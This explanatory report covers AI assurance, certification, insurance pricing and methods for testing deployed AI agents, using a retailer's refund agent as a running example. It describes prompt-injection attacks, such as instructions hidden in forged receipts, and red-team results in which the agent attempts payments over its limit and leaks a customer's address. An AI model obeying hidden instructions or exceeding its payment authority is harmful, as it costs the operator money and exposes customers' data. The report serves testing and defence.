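# Common methods for testing AI systems: assurance, certification and insurance

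## What does it mean to assure an AI system, and who relies on the result?

AI assurance is the work of gathering and judging evidence about an AI system so that other people can rely on a claim about it. The claim might be that a chatbot quotes correct prices, or that a company properly controls the AI it uses. Software teams test their own products, but assurance starts when someone outside the team has to act on the result, such as a hospital deciding whether to buy the system or an insurer deciding what premium to charge.

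The term "assurance" comes from accountancy. The UK government's *Introduction to AI assurance* (2024) divides AI assurance into measuring how a system behaves, evaluating what the measurements imply, and communicating the findings. Communication belongs in the definition because outsiders have no reason to rely on evidence they cannot interpret.

Standards organisations write criteria for AI assurance, certifiers check companies against them, and governments, specialist testing firms and some insurers run their own tests. The UK government's *Trusted third-party AI assurance roadmap* (2025) estimated that the British AI assurance market had over 524 companies and produced about £1.01 billion of added value in 2024, though independent assessors made up a relatively small part of it.

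### The organisation, the model and the system

An assessor can examine an organisation, a model or an AI system. Assessing an organisation means examining its policies, its lines of responsibility and how it manages AI. The model is the trained component that produces the outputs, and it often comes from a different company. The AI system is the whole deployed product, including the model and its instructions, data, tools, permissions, safeguards and human checks. The UK government illustrated the difference between a model and a system with GPT-4, a model, and ChatGPT, a product that used it.

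Suppose a furniture retailer puts a customer-service assistant on its website. The retailer rents the model from a large developer, writes the instructions, connects the order database and lets the assistant pay refunds of up to £200 without staff approval. A certifier has checked the retailer against ISO/IEC 42001, an international standard for managing AI within an organisation, and found a named person in charge and a working complaints procedure. The developer has published excellent scores for the model on a benchmark, a fixed set of tests used to compare models. Both results can be sound and the assistant may still pay anyone who uploads a forged receipt, because nobody has tested the installed assistant for this.

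Testing an AI system also doesn't assess the organisation that uses it. A testing firm might spend a week in May feeding the assistant forged receipts and find that it rejects nearly all of them. In June a manager raises the refund limit to £2,000. This is a material change, meaning a change to the system or its use that could invalidate the earlier assessment. Whether anyone at the retailer notices depends on the organisation, which the testing firm never examined. The May result is also very weak evidence about a rival retailer's assistant that uses the same model with different instructions and tools.

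### Audit, certification and accreditation

Vendors use these words loosely. *Conformity assessment* (2020), the shared vocabulary of the International Organization for Standardization and the International Electrotechnical Commission (ISO/IEC), gives them stricter meanings. ISO/IEC reviewed and confirmed it in 2025.

Conformity assessment, in that vocabulary, means demonstrating that something fulfils specified requirements. The object assessed can be a product, a set of data, a person or an organisation, so knowing that a company "passed" isn't enough to know what was assessed. The assessment can also show that the requirements are not fulfilled. Testing and auditing are two ways of doing it. A tester follows a procedure to determine a characteristic of the object, such as its error rate. An auditor collects relevant information and judges objectively how far the object meets requirements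 set beforehand.

Assurance is the wider idea, because some useful forms of it don't end in a pass or fail. The UK government counts impact assessments as assurance, in which a company tries to anticipate a system's wider effects, such as those on equality or the environment. It recommends such qualitative methods where uncertainty is high, and quantitative ones where an assessor can measure the subject objectively.

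Who does the checking matters as much as the method. ISO/IEC call an activity first-party when the provider of the object carries it out, or hires a consultant to do so and controls the work. A second party, such as a purchaser or a regulator acting to protect consumers, has a user's interest in the object. A third party is independent of the provider and has no user interest. An insurer that tests a client's AI system is hard to classify because it neither supplies nor uses the system but will pay if the system fails.

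Certification is a third party's formal statement that the object meets the stated criteria. When a provider makes the same statement about its own product, it is called a declaration. Every such statement has a scope, and its issuer can suspend or withdraw it if the object stops meeting the criteria.

In accreditation, an accreditation body examines a certifier or test laboratory and formally confirms that it is competent, impartial and consistent in a particular kind of assessment. In Britain the United Kingdom Accreditation Service (UKAS) does this. UKAS accredits the certifier that certifies the retailer, but does not itself assess the retailer's assistant. In September 2025, according to the UK government, UKAS was still piloting accreditation for bodies that certify AI management systems.

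### Why conformity is not compliance

A certificate of conformity is a technical finding that stated criteria have been met, which is different from a finding of legal compliance. ISO/IEC expressly exclude legal compliance from their vocabulary and add that a statement of conformity "does not, of itself, provide contractual or other legal guarantees".

A system can meet a standard and still break the law, as a bias audit shows. In an example from the UK government, a company uses AI to sift job applicants, and an outside auditor finds that the model favours people who live in a certain area. Home address may correlate with ethnicity or age. To turn the audit into a conformity assessment, somebody must first write down what to measure and how large a difference is acceptable. A system could stay within that limit and still produce a decision that breaks equality law, because the law may cover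 a group the criteria left out, or the treatment of one particular applicant. A company can also miss a demanding voluntary standard without breaking any law.

The two overlap. Criteria can come directly from a regulation, and some assessors offer compliance audits, which check whether a company meets legal requirements such as data-protection law. But the auditor's conclusion is still an opinion for others to weigh. How much it counts in a dispute depends on the jurisdiction and the claim.

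### Who reads the result

The same evidence may reach people with quite different decisions to take.

| Reader | Decision |
|---|---|
| Developer | Whether to release the system, and what to fix first |
| Business customer | Whether to buy it, for which tasks, and with how much human checking |
| Regulator | Whether to allow the use, investigate it or order a change |
| Court | Who must answer for a harm that has already happened |
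| Insurer | Whether to cover losses from it, on what terms and at what price |

Even a messy list of faults is useful to a developer. Business customers need to know how the system behaves in their own setting, and most never see the inside of the model. A court has to divide responsibility for one past event between several companies. *Understanding AI Insurance and the role it plays in AI Assurance* (2025), by the trade association techUK, describes a discriminatory hiring tool for which the employer, the software vendor, the people who trained the model and the suppliers of the data might all bear some of the blame. A certificate that covers only the employer's management would do little to help a court divide that blame.

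Demand for AI assurance from outside the organisations being assessed seems to be growing. techUK's *DSIT's AI Assurance Roadmap Takes its Next Step* (2026) describes investors who require assurance evidence before they invest, procurement teams that have begun to write AI governance into contracts, and insurers that consider assurance when they decide on cover. techUK has a stake in this market and gives no figures, so this is better evidence that demand is growing than of how large it is.

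### How insurance works

An insurer promises to pay for certain losses and charges a premium for the promise. The underwriter is the person or firm that decides whether to accept a risk, on what terms and at what price. NAIC's *Glossary of Insurance Terms*, from the association of US state insurance regulators, uses "pure premium" for the part of the price that equals expected losses, before expenses, taxes and profit. Two quantities determine it:

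pure premium = frequency of loss × average severity of loss

In an invented example, 2% of 1,000 retailers with refund assistants suffer a loss each year, at an average cost of £50,000. The pure premium is 0.02 × £50,000, or £1,000 per retailer. If the true frequency is 5%, the pure premium is £2,500, and an insurer that charged for 2% can expect to lose money.

For established risks, underwriters can use past claims to estimate both the frequency and the severity of losses. There are few claims for AI, so according to techUK, underwriters may instead use simulation or the cost of a comparable human mistake, such as a doctor's misdiagnosis. The cost of a human mistake helps them estimate severity, but not how often the AI will make that mistake.

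The Geneva Association (2026), an insurance-industry research body, rated generative AI (AI that produces text, images or other content) against nine long-standing criteria for whether a risk is insurable. All the worst ratings were on actuarial criteria, which include loss frequency, loss size and the insurer's lack of information about its customer. The association acknowledges that such ratings are subjective.

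The lack of information causes harm through adverse selection, the tendency of people with a higher than average chance of loss to seek more insurance. Suppose half of the 1,000 retailers are careful, with a loss frequency of 1%, and half are careless, with 3%. An insurer that cannot tell them apart must charge everyone £1,000. Careful retailers have expected losses of only £500 each, so some of them leave. The average risk of those who remain rises, and the insurer has to raise the price towards £1,500. There are hints of this in the association's survey of business insurance customers in six countries, where firms that had suffered severe failures of generative AI showed more demand for insurance. A test that separated careful retailers from careless ones would let the insurer quote each group a different price.

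Moral hazard is the related risk that a policyholder takes less care once somebody else will pay for losses. Insurers can respond by putting conditions in the policy, and the Geneva Association lists model audits, third-party certificates and limits on use as possible conditions. An insurer may therefore want one assessment to set the price and another to check that the customer is meeting the conditions.

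### Silent cover, exclusions and accumulation

Until recently, most insurers did not charge specifically for AI because their policies did not mention it. Lyons (2026) describes in *Arising Out of AI?* how general liability, professional liability and cyber policies covered AI losses only because no wording excluded them, which is known as silent cover. Affirmative cover expressly includes AI losses, while an exclusion removes them. Insurers went through the same sequence with hacking losses about twenty years ago, when the discovery of "silent cyber" led many to add exclusions and then to a market in dedicated cyber policies.

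In January 2026 the Insurance Services Office, which drafts standard US policy forms, introduced optional exclusions for generative AI. One of them removes cover for bodily injury, property damage, and personal and advertising injury "arising out of" generative AI, which it defines broadly. According to Law360's *UK Carriers Tackle 'Silent AI' In Policy Updates*, some British insurers are moving to wording that explicitly covers AI across major commercial lines, while American insurers concentrate on exclusions. Customers may not have noticed these changes. In the Geneva Association survey, more than 60% of firms with over 50 employees believed their existing insurance already covered generative AI risks.

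AI errors worry insurers partly because they repeat. Lyons gives the example of a miscalibrated vision system that passes a whole defective production run, leading to thousands of identical claims instead of one. Accumulation risk is the same problem across customers, where one fault causes losses for many policyholders at once.

If each of the 1,000 retailers has an independent 2% chance of a claim each year, the insurer expects 20 claims a year and would receive more than 35 in fewer than one year in a thousand. If instead all the retailers use the same model, and a fault in it hits all of them once in fifty years on average, each retailer's chance of a claim is still 2% a year and the pure premium is still £1,000. But in a year when the fault occurs, the insurer owes £50 million and has collected only £1 million in pure premiums. Testing each retailer's assistant separately would not reveal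 this risk, so the insurer has to know which model each one depends on.

Insurers protect themselves against bad years partly by setting low limits on payouts and partly by buying reinsurance, in which another insurer takes on some of the losses in return for a premium. Reinsurance spreads the £50 million over more companies. It works less well if the reinsurer has also taken on risks from a dozen other insurers whose customers use that same model.

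### One system, several assessments

The furniture retailer's assistant could easily go through four assessments in a year. A certifier audits the retailer's management and issues a certificate. The company that processes the retailer's payments sends a security questionnaire. A testing firm carries out red teaming, a deliberate attempt to make the system fail or break its rules, and delivers a list of successful attacks. The insurer then asks its own questions and produces a quote. Two assessments with the same name may also rest on different evidence, because assessors' access ranges from a system's inner workings down to the relevant documents, as the UK government notes.

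In a November 2024 market study, the UK government found that sectors and countries used different frameworks and terminology, which had fragmented AI governance and made assurance from one setting hard to use in another. *Mind the Gap*, a paper from Stanford's Center for International Security and Cooperation, describes both the frameworks for AI audits and the criteria for accrediting auditors as still evolving.

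Suppose the red team got a wrongful refund out of the assistant in 7 of 200 attempts. The retailer should fix that, but the testers picked those attempts because they looked likely to work, so 3.5% is not the rate at which ordinary customers will cost the retailer money. The certificate contains no rate. An underwriter with both the red team's results and the certificate still has no frequency to put into the formula, and may well commission a fifth assessment to get one.

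## What should be tested in an AI system, and how?

An underwriter who wants to estimate how often an AI system will cause losses needs a test of that particular system doing the work it is used for. Most of the effort comes before the test, in deciding what counts as the system, what could go wrong and what result would be good enough.

*Underwriting the Agent Economy* (Trout, Koyejo and colleagues, 2026) treats this kind of testing as part of a plan for insuring AI agents, which are AI systems that plan and act with little or no human oversight. The lead author, Cristian Trout, works for the Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company (AIUC), an insurance-linked business that certifies AI agents. His 36 co-authors come from insurers, universities, AI developers and elsewhere, but only Trout vouches for every claim. AIUC's *Response to Consultation* describes the steps of an assessment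 in more detail. AIUC sent it in July 2026 to the Financial Stability Board, an international body that monitors the financial system, which lists the company among the respondents to its consultation on the adoption of AI in finance (FSB, 2026).

AIUC discloses a commercial interest in third-party assurance, which is a reason for caution about how much testing it recommends. There is less reason for caution about the steps themselves, because most of them also appear in the *Starter Kit for Testing LLM-Based Applications for Safety and Reliability* (2026), voluntary guidelines from Singapore's Infocomm Media Development Authority (IMDA) for products built on large language models (LLMs).

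### The system and its limits

For example, an American retailer might use an AI customer-service agent to make 200,000 refund decisions a year. A customer writes in, perhaps with a photograph or a receipt. The agent looks up the order, checks the returns policy, and pays or refuses. It can pay up to $200 on its own, but a member of staff must approve anything larger. If it wrongly paid $200 on every decision, the retailer would lose $40 million a year. Nobody expects this, but it is the most the retailer could lose through refunds that staff haven't approved.

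The assessor begins by fixing the system boundary, which separates what is under test from what is not. AIUC gives a long list of things that may fall inside it. For the refund agent they come to:

- the model, down to its exact version
- the retailer's instructions, and the returns policy that the agent looks up
- the tools for finding orders, paying refunds and sending emails
- the account the agent acts under, with its permissions
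- anything the agent remembers from one conversation to the next
- the staff who approve large refunds
- the logs, the alarms and the switch that turns the agent off

Testing should also cover the staff who review refunds above the $200 limit, because they may approve every one without reading it. The limit would then provide no protection, and a test of the software alone wouldn't reveal the problem.

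The next step is to define the operating envelope, meaning the tasks, users, tools, limits and approvals within which the assessor examines the system and the retailer may run it. In this example, the envelope might cover refunds on the retailer's own orders, up to $200 per order, for customers in the United States, in English, with no memory between conversations. A good result within that envelope doesn't show how the system would handle a customer who writes in Spanish. To extend the envelope, the retailer needs evidence that covers the extension.

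### What could go wrong

IMDA describes two ways to list an AI system's risks. An assessor can start from a published catalogue of AI risks and remove those that don't apply, which is slower but easier to defend to a regulator. Or the assessor can ask the company, and the people its system affects, what they fear. The Starter Kit concentrates on five common risks: inaccuracy, biased decisions, undesirable content, data leakage and vulnerability to adversarial prompts. IMDA has left agents to later versions, so the five don't include an agent taking an action it has no authority to take, and they are not enough for testing a refund agent.

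Tests should cover four main dangers. The agent may pay refunds it should refuse, or refuse refunds it should pay. It may make unauthorised tool calls, such as a payment above its limit or on somebody else's order. It may leak one customer's data to another. It may also be vulnerable to prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in material that the system reads. For example, a forged receipt could contain tiny text telling the agent to approve the claim. Prompt injection can cause the other three failures, but it needs its own tests because honest customers will never trigger it. A fuller plan would also check for bias, for instance whether the agent refuses more often when the customer's name suggests a particular ethnic group.

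Some risks can be identified before any testing. Trout and colleagues cite a "rule of two", under which an agent should have permission for at most two of three things: handling untrusted input, reading private data, and communicating externally or making important changes. An attacker usually needs all three to gain access, reach something valuable and take it. The refund agent does all three, since it reads whatever customers send, looks up their orders and pays out money. The retailer can realistically have ordinary software check each payment against the order, and test the whole system more rigorously, since having a person approve every payment would leave little need for the agent.

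### Four methods of testing

A benchmark works like a school exam. The tester marks every system's answers against the same key. Trout and colleagues call benchmarks blunt instruments, useful for triage and for spotting trends but less useful for pricing a specific deployment. A retailer choosing between two models could sensibly start with a benchmark, but no public benchmark contains that retailer's returns policy. IMDA also points out that a fixed set of questions covers only the failures its writers thought of and is poorly suited to testing long conversations.

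The underwriter needs a performance evaluation to estimate the missing frequency. This is a non-adversarial test of one system under the conditions it will meet in use. The tester runs realistic refund requests through the installed agent and counts the wrong decisions. The resulting error rate is reliable only if the sample resembles the requests the agent will receive. A sample taken entirely from spring, for example, could miss a rise in gifts returned without receipts at Christmas. The rate is also a poor guide to how the agent will handle fraudsters, who change their approach when one stops working.

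Red teaming tests how the system responds to fraudsters. The testers argue with it, disguise their requests or plant instructions in documents. Trout and colleagues recommend long exchanges, because an agent that refuses the first request may give in by the tenth. A successful attack proves that a weakness exists, but if every attack fails, there may still be weaknesses that these testers didn't find with the time and access they had. Trout and colleagues also consider red teaming well suited to finding the upper bound on how severe a failure could be. That seems too generous, because a better attacker might cause a worse failure than the red team did. The firmest bound on a single refund is the $200 limit, provided that the payment software enforces it whatever the agent requests.

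In chaos testing, the tester deliberately breaks something in or around the system and watches what happens. Netflix, Amazon and Google pioneered the practice for conventional software. For example, a tester could let a retailer's AI agent pay a customer $80, block the payment service's confirmation, and see whether the agent pays again. In systems where several agents work together, a tester can corrupt one agent's output and see whether the others catch the error or pass it on. Chaos testing shows how a system handles the faults the tester injects, but not how often those faults occur. To find that out, the retailer would have to look at its own outage records.

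Public bodies differ on which of these methods is essential. *Statement 28* of the Digital Transformation Agency's technical standard for AI requires Australian government agencies to carry out failure testing and fault injection, but only recommends red teaming. That order of priority is hard to defend for an agent that strangers can write to.

The names of tests also vary in meaning. IMDA counts harmless simulations of ordinary users as red teaming, which Trout and colleagues would call performance evaluation. IMDA also uses "benchmark" for a set of questions that a company writes for its own product. A buyer who reads that a system "passed red teaming" should find out whether the testers were trying to break it.

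### The test plan and its pass marks

IMDA tells companies to set their thresholds before testing, so that nobody can move them after seeing the results. Some thresholds, which it calls hard gates, allow no failures. Others require the system to do at least as well as the people it replaces, its previous version or a competing product. Litmus, a testing service for Singapore's government chatbots, has a default pass mark of 95% safe responses over 1,600 prompts, but one failure in a high-stakes category, such as harmful specialised advice, requires investigation whatever the overall score.

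Suppose the retailer knows that its human staff wrongly pay about 0.5% of refund requests and wrongly refuse about 1%. It requires the agent's error rates to be no higher than these, and sets pass/fail requirements for the other criteria.

| Danger | Method | What the tester does | Pass mark |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong refunds | Performance evaluation | Runs 2,000 past requests, drawn at random from a whole year, and compares each decision with one that two experienced staff agreed on | At most 10 wrong payments (0.5%) and 20 wrong refusals (1%) |
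| Unauthorised tool calls | Red teaming | Makes 500 attempts to obtain an unapproved payment above $200, repeat payments on one order, or a payment on somebody else's order | No unauthorised payment goes through |
| Data leaks | Red teaming | Plants invented customers in a copy of the database and tries to extract their details in 500 conversations of up to 20 turns | No planted detail comes out |
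| Prompt injection | Red teaming | Hides instructions in 300 receipts, photographs and forwarded emails | No hidden instruction causes a payment or a disclosure |
| Faults in connected software | Chaos testing | Makes the order database and payment service fail in 20 different ways | No double payments, and the agent hands the case to a person |

Counting wrong refusals matters because an agent that refused everybody would pass every other test in the table. The sample for wrong refunds is larger than IMDA's rule of thumb of at least 100 to 200 prompts for a broad topic. With 200 requests and an error rate of 0.5%, the tester would expect one wrong payment, too few to tell a good agent from a mediocre one. The hard gates have a similar weakness, since no failures in 500 attempts doesn't mean the true failure rate is zero.

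AIUC would want two kinds of evidence about unauthorised tool calls. In its example of an unauthorised refund, the assessor first looks at how the company has configured the controls: which tools the agent may use, what limits apply and whether the system logs each call. A tester then tries to get past the controls, because configuration records show that a limit exists but not whether it works.

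### How much the tester can see

What a test plan can find depends on how much access the retailer gives the tester. A tester who has only the chat window can read "your refund is on its way" but cannot tell whether the agent paid once, twice or not at all. Logs of the agent's tool calls show which happened. A tester who can also read the agent's instructions can design more targeted attacks, and one with a separate copy of the whole system can add fake customers and break the payment service without harming anyone. The chaos tests and the data-leak test in the table require such a copy.

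IMDA distinguishes output testing, which treats the system as a closed box, from component testing, which examines the steps inside. A system that looks up the wrong document but still gives the right answer will pass output testing. AI Verify Foundation's *Assurance Pilot Main Report* (2025) describes an example from Changi General Hospital in Singapore, where an AI application summarised patients' medical reports and recommended follow-up checks. The testing firm Softserve began by comparing the final output with a human expert's version. It then added a check on the facts that the model had extracted from each report, and another that ran those facts through the decision tree in the medical guideline. If a recommendation was wrong, the testers could see whether the application had misread the report or misapplied the guideline. The extra checks needed only simple scripts, so they didn't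 depend on one language model judging another.

AIUC argues that a model's written reasoning may not match the steps it actually took, so assessors should rely on records of what happened: the inputs, the documents retrieved, the tool calls and their results, the permissions used and any human approvals. This is clearly right for refunds, because a payment log is evidence that the agent paid, while the agent's explanation of why it paid is just more text generated by the model.

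Companies have reasons to limit testers' access, including customers' privacy, security and the work of setting up a test copy. Trout and colleagues suggest that insurers reward deeper access with meaningfully lower premiums. Testers should at least report what access they had, because "no data leaks found" is much weaker evidence if they could use only the chat window.

### Running, fixing and retesting

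A language model can answer the same request differently on different occasions, so IMDA recommends repeating the tests, or at least part of them. Testers can easily score the refund decisions by comparing the payment log with the agreed answers. Free text is harder to score, and testers often use a second language model, which is quick and cheap, to judge whether the agent explained a refusal accurately and politely. IMDA warns that these models can be inconsistent from run to run and can score longer answers higher, so human experts should check a sample of their scores.

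Suppose the first run produces 14 wrong payments out of 2,000, or 0.7%, and 15 wrong refusals. The red team persuades the agent to attempt 11 payments above its limit, but the payment software blocks them all. The agent reveals one planted customer's address on the sixteenth turn of a conversation. The prompt injection and chaos tests find nothing.

The agent has failed the tests for wrong payments and data leaks. The 11 blocked payments count as passes, but they should still be reported because they show that the model gives in and that only the payment software stopped the money from going out. A total score would hide all this. IMDA advises breaking results down by category and reading the individual failures. Doing so here shows that nine of the 14 wrong payments involve sale items, for which the agent was looking up last year's returns policy. The retailer replaces the policy and changes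 the order tool so that it returns only the logged-in customer's orders.

The tester draws a fresh sample of requests because the retailer had already seen the original 2,000 when it repaired the system. The new sample contains six wrong payments, or 0.3%, and wrong refusals are still within their limit. Some of the improvement may be due to chance. The red team repeats the attack that worked and tries new ones, but extracts none of the planted details.

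At 0.3%, the retailer should still expect about 600 wrong payments a year, costing at most $120,000, assuming every one is for $200. AIUC wants the final record to list this remaining risk with the pass marks, the findings, the repairs and any conditions of approval. It also insists that the company running the system, not the assessor, decides whether that risk is acceptable.

### What should trigger another assessment

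AIUC's list of material changes covers the model, instructions, data, tools, permissions, memory, human oversight, suppliers, customers and scale. It also includes the threat environment, so an assessment can go out of date even if the system hasn't changed. If somebody publishes a new way to hide instructions in photographs, the retailer's earlier test result becomes much weaker evidence that its system can resist prompt injection.

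Repeating the full assessment after each change would be expensive. AIUC prefers a targeted reassessment, in which the company identifies the risks and controls a change affects and retests them. For the refund agent, the retailer could agree the following in advance.

| Change | Tests to repeat |
|---|---|
| The supplier replaces the model with a new version | All of them |
| The retailer raises the limit from $200 to $500 | Wrong refunds on larger orders, unauthorised tool calls and prompt injection |
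| The agent starts to remember earlier conversations | Data leaks and prompt injection |
| The retailer begins selling in Canada | Wrong refunds, with Canadian orders and consumer rules |
| The agent makes a serious error in use, or narrowly avoids one | Whichever test should have caught it |

AIUC allows the narrower reassessment only if the company can show that the rest of the system is unaffected. This can be hard with a language model. For example, a new instruction to "be more sympathetic", meant to change an agent's tone, may also lead it to pay more doubtful claims. Rerunning a small, fixed set of refund requests after every edit to the instructions would be an inexpensive way to check for this.

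The retailer also has to know when its supplier updates the model, or it can't act on the first row of the table. AIUC therefore includes suppliers' duties to give notice of changes among the evidence to collect. Scheduled tests can also catch changes that a supplier doesn't report. IMDA suggests periodic checks with a subset of the original questions, and Trout and colleagues note that some standards already require technical evaluations every quarter.

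### Singapore's pilot

The hospital test was part of the Global AI Assurance Pilot, which IMDA and its non-profit subsidiary, the AI Verify Foundation, launched in February 2025. The pilot matched 17 organisations that had deployed generative AI applications with 16 specialist testing firms. About half of the 33 were based in Singapore, and the rest came from eight other places, including Britain, the United States and Germany. Every application had to be live or in preparation for launch. An outside firm had to test the application itself, not just the underlying model. The pilot did not cover checks on a company's processes.

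The 17 applications in the pilot ranged from a bank's email-writing tool to an airport chatbot. Twelve served the organisation's staff and five served outsiders. A person checked the output of 12 of the 17. Only three used a language model to direct an agent's steps, so the pilot offers limited evidence about systems like the refund agent.

Inaccuracy was the most common risk, listed for 15 of the applications, followed by breaches of rules specific to the use and unsafe content, with nine each. Testers used red teaming on seven applications and public benchmarks on only five, mainly for general risks such as toxic content. They more often used purpose-made test data and simulations of unusual situations, on nine or ten applications each. The testing firm Resaro came closest to chaos testing, which was not one of the pilot's categories, when it took 100 ordinary queries to an anti-money-laundering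 assistant and introduced missing values, wrong numbers and faulty logic.

Thirteen of the 17 had trouble finding or generating suitable test data, by far the most common difficulty. Even the hospital, which had historical records, needed people to relabel them. Deciding how to score an answer was also harder than it looked. A "faithfulness" score can measure whether the source supports everything in an answer, or only whether the source contradicts any of it, and the two can give very different results for the same text. A summary of a colonoscopy report might score well overall and still be useless because it gives the wrong number of polyps.

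Many of the tests took 50 to 100 hours of work over two to four weeks, though a few took hundreds of hours. Most testers ran a few hundred cases, and two ran tens or hundreds of thousands. A few hundred cases are enough to find common faults but far too few to find rare ones reliably. To be 99.99% confident of catching a failure that occurs 0.01% of the time, a tester needs about 92,000 prompts. Guardrails AI, one of the testing firms, put the number at about 10,000 in the pilot's report, and IMDA repeated that figure in its Starter Kit, but 10,000 prompts give only a 63% chance of seeing such a failure even once.

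The pilot is good evidence that outside firms can test real applications in a few weeks, at a cost an ordinary company could afford. It does not show how safe those applications were, because the organisers did not ask to see the test results. It also does not show that two testers would reach the same outcome on the same system, which some participants wanted standards to ensure. Changi Airport's chatbot had two testers, but one attacked it while the other simulated ordinary travellers. OECD's *Global AI Assurance Sandbox* (2026) describes the successor programme, which began in July 2025, as ongoing.

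### Carnegie Mellon's framework

The checks on process that Singapore excluded are central to a framework from Carnegie Mellon University. In *Toward Third-Party Assurance of AI Systems*, Kim, Kuehnert and colleagues (2026) start from the view that an assessor should examine both how people built and ran a system and how well it works.

The assessor first identifies the people in six roles: leaders, designers, developers, deployers, users and people affected by the system. A responsibility matrix sets out what each should have done at each stage, from the decision to use AI to monitoring. The assessor interviews them with a prepared set of questions and collects the data, code, models and documents. A second matrix describes good practice for each stage, and the assessor grades both the process and its outcome as lagging, basic, intermediate or industry-leading. The final report gives the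 whole system one of four grades. The lowest means that the assessor had too little access to evaluate the system, which sensibly stops a company from getting a respectable result by withholding evidence.

For the refund agent, the interviews could reveal problems that the test plan would miss. A support worker might mention that her team approves every refund above $200 because they have only ten seconds to review each one, or that nobody has told them how to switch the agent off.

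Kim and colleagues tried the framework on two real systems. One was a tool for tagging business documents at a large private company, where they interviewed four employees. The other helped a public agency allocate housing assistance, and they interviewed seven people there. They also asked six experts in assurance, auditing or governance to comment on the framework.

Management had pushed the document tool through to show that the company was doing something with AI, with little evidence that the tool was technically feasible. Nobody had adequately consulted the intended users, and the company never deployed it. At the housing agency, a user wanted to know how the model affected the people it was supposed to help but had no way to find out. Both projects had also lost part of their records through staff turnover, and the housing project had been through three teams. Kim and colleagues conclude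 that if a company can afford only one assessment, an early one may be the most valuable.

These findings are useful, but they come only from interviews. The team did not collect the systems' data, performance results or documentation, which assessors using the framework are supposed to collect. The trial therefore provides little evidence of how well the framework measures outcomes, and none of whether its advice improves systems. Both cases were retrospective, and the team used the document tool to develop the framework as well as to test it. The funders included the US National Institute of Standards and Technology and the accounting firm PwC, which was also one of the testers in Singapore.

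Most of the experts thought the framework was comprehensive and easy for a professional to learn. They were divided on how often assessors would make mistakes using it, and some expected different assessors to reach different judgements. One expert, a lawyer at a large car company, could not imagine any organisation they had worked with submitting to third-party assurance, because internal teams know the business and the system better. Kim and colleagues accept that companies currently lack an incentive to go through the process.

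## When can two test results be compared?

Suppose a vendor offers the retailer a different refund agent with an advertised wrong-payment rate of 0.2%, while the retailer's own agent scored 0.3% in its retest. These two percentages aren't enough to conclude that the vendor's agent is better, though it may well be. The vendor may have tested with stricter instructions, ignored errors below $50, or run so few requests that one more mistake would have changed which agent scored better.

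Two scores can differ because the systems differ, because the testers used different methods, or by chance. A buyer cares only about the difference between the systems. To isolate it, the testers have to use the same method, or report their methods in enough detail for a reader to judge how any differences affected the scores. They also have to state how far chance alone could have moved each score.

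### What has to match

| Fix or report | For the refund agent | How a difference could change the score |
|---|---|---|
| System version | Exact model, the company that hosts it, date of the test | A host may run a compressed copy of the model that makes more mistakes |
| Instructions | Full text, and the returns policy in force | An instruction to be sympathetic may lead to more doubtful payments |
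| Tools | Order search, payments and email, with any checks built into them | Without the payment check, a blocked payment becomes a real one |
| Sampling settings | Temperature (how much randomness goes into the model's choice of words), length limits, reasoning effort | A tight length limit can cut the agent off before it has looked up the order |
| Attempts | How many times the agent handles each request, and how the tester combines the results | An agent may refuse a claim once and pay it the next time |
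| Grader | Staff, a fixed rule or a language model, with its known error rates | A lenient grader misses failures |
| Definition of failure | Wrong payments only, or wrong refusals too | The same run can produce two very different rates |

Changing the definition of failure can change the reported failure rate more than any repair does. For the refund agent's first run, a tester who counts only the 14 wrong payments reports 0.7%, and one who also counts the 15 wrong refusals reports 1.45%. The red team made 500 attempts, which led to 11 blocked payments. The failure rate is zero if failure means that money left the account, and 2.2% if it means that the model attempted the payment.

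The number of attempts can have an even larger effect. Suppose the agent wrongly pays a certain doubtful claim 20% of the time. A customer who submits it five times, in separate conversations, gets the money at least once with probability 1 − 0.8⁵, or 67%. Researchers often report "pass@k", which counts a task as solved if any of k attempts succeeds. This is reasonable for a maths problem whose answer anyone can check, but not for refunds, because a correct decision on the fifth attempt doesn't recover money wrongly paid on the first four.

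Testers should score outputs the same way in every comparison, according to *Best Practice* (2026) from the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, a group of government bodies from nine countries and the European Union. How the models generate those outputs can vary if the purpose is to find out what each model can do at its best, because instructions that suit one model may not suit another. A retailer choosing between two models could therefore let each vendor adjust the instructions for its own model, provided that both get the same time to do it and neither sees the final test requests.

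Testers cannot eliminate all variation. The network warns that a model's outputs can vary even at a temperature of zero, for instance because of how the hosting company batches requests, and that the same model can have materially different capabilities on different hosts. If a system depends on a rented model, the model's name is therefore not an adequate record of what was tested.

### The same test in different hands

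Members of the network have run several exercises to see how much these details matter. In the first, the government AI safety institutes of the United States, Britain and Singapore tested the same open model, Llama-3.1 405B, on the same public benchmarks. Singapore AISI's *A Pilot Testing Exercise from the International Network of AI Safety Institutes* (2024) reports that their scores on a set of school maths problems were 96.4%, 94.8% and 89.9%. All three gave the model eight worked examples and let it reason step by step, and the American and Singaporean teams used the same examples.

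The teams shared their code and read the transcripts together. They traced the gap to the software that extracted the final answer from the model's text, and to limits on the length of that text. Corrections raised Singapore's score from 89.9% to 96.2% without any change to the model.

Their scores on a reading-comprehension benchmark also differed, although this time nobody had made a mistake. The British score was 73.3, the Singaporean 77.5 and the American 82.7. The Americans had asked the model to reason before answering and had spent extra time improving their instructions. A reader who saw only one of these scores would not know that the choice of instructions could change the result by about nine points.

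A later exercise is closer to the refund agent, and its results are more worrying. Singapore and South Korea tested three models as agents on routine office and customer-service tasks, including refund requests, and checked whether they completed the work without leaking sensitive data. The two institutes agreed on the core tasks and the main test parameters. Each then ran 11 scenarios ten times per model in its own software environment, for a total of 660 runs. These are the results for two of the measures in Singapore AISI's *Testing AI Agents for Data Leakage Risks in Realistic Tasks* (2026):

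| Model | Fully safe, Singapore | Fully safe, Korea | Fully correct and safe, Singapore | Fully correct and safe, Korea |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 57% | 35% | 39% | 8% |
| B | 36% | 14% | 14% | 3% |
| C | 14% | 3% | 2% | 0% |

Both institutes ranked the models in the same order, so a company that only wanted to choose a model would have made the same decision from either set of results. But their figures for how often Model A does its job safely differed widely, with one almost five times the other. Singapore AISI attributes the difference to the set-up and to the scaffolding, the software that gives a model tools and returns their output to it.

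The scores that agreed were also hard to compare. Model C met a similar share of individual safety conditions in Singapore (64%) and Korea (60%). But the testers marked a condition as not applicable if the agent hadn't reached the relevant step. For example, an agent that never sent an email couldn't leak a medical record in it. The testers marked 26% of Model C's conditions as not applicable in Singapore and 82% in Korea, where the score was based on only 47 conditions. Korea also excluded 41 of the model's 110 runs for exceeding the step limit, compared with 13 in Singapore. Similarly, a refund agent that crashed on most requests would have a low wrong-payment rate, which would be misleading unless the report included the crashes.

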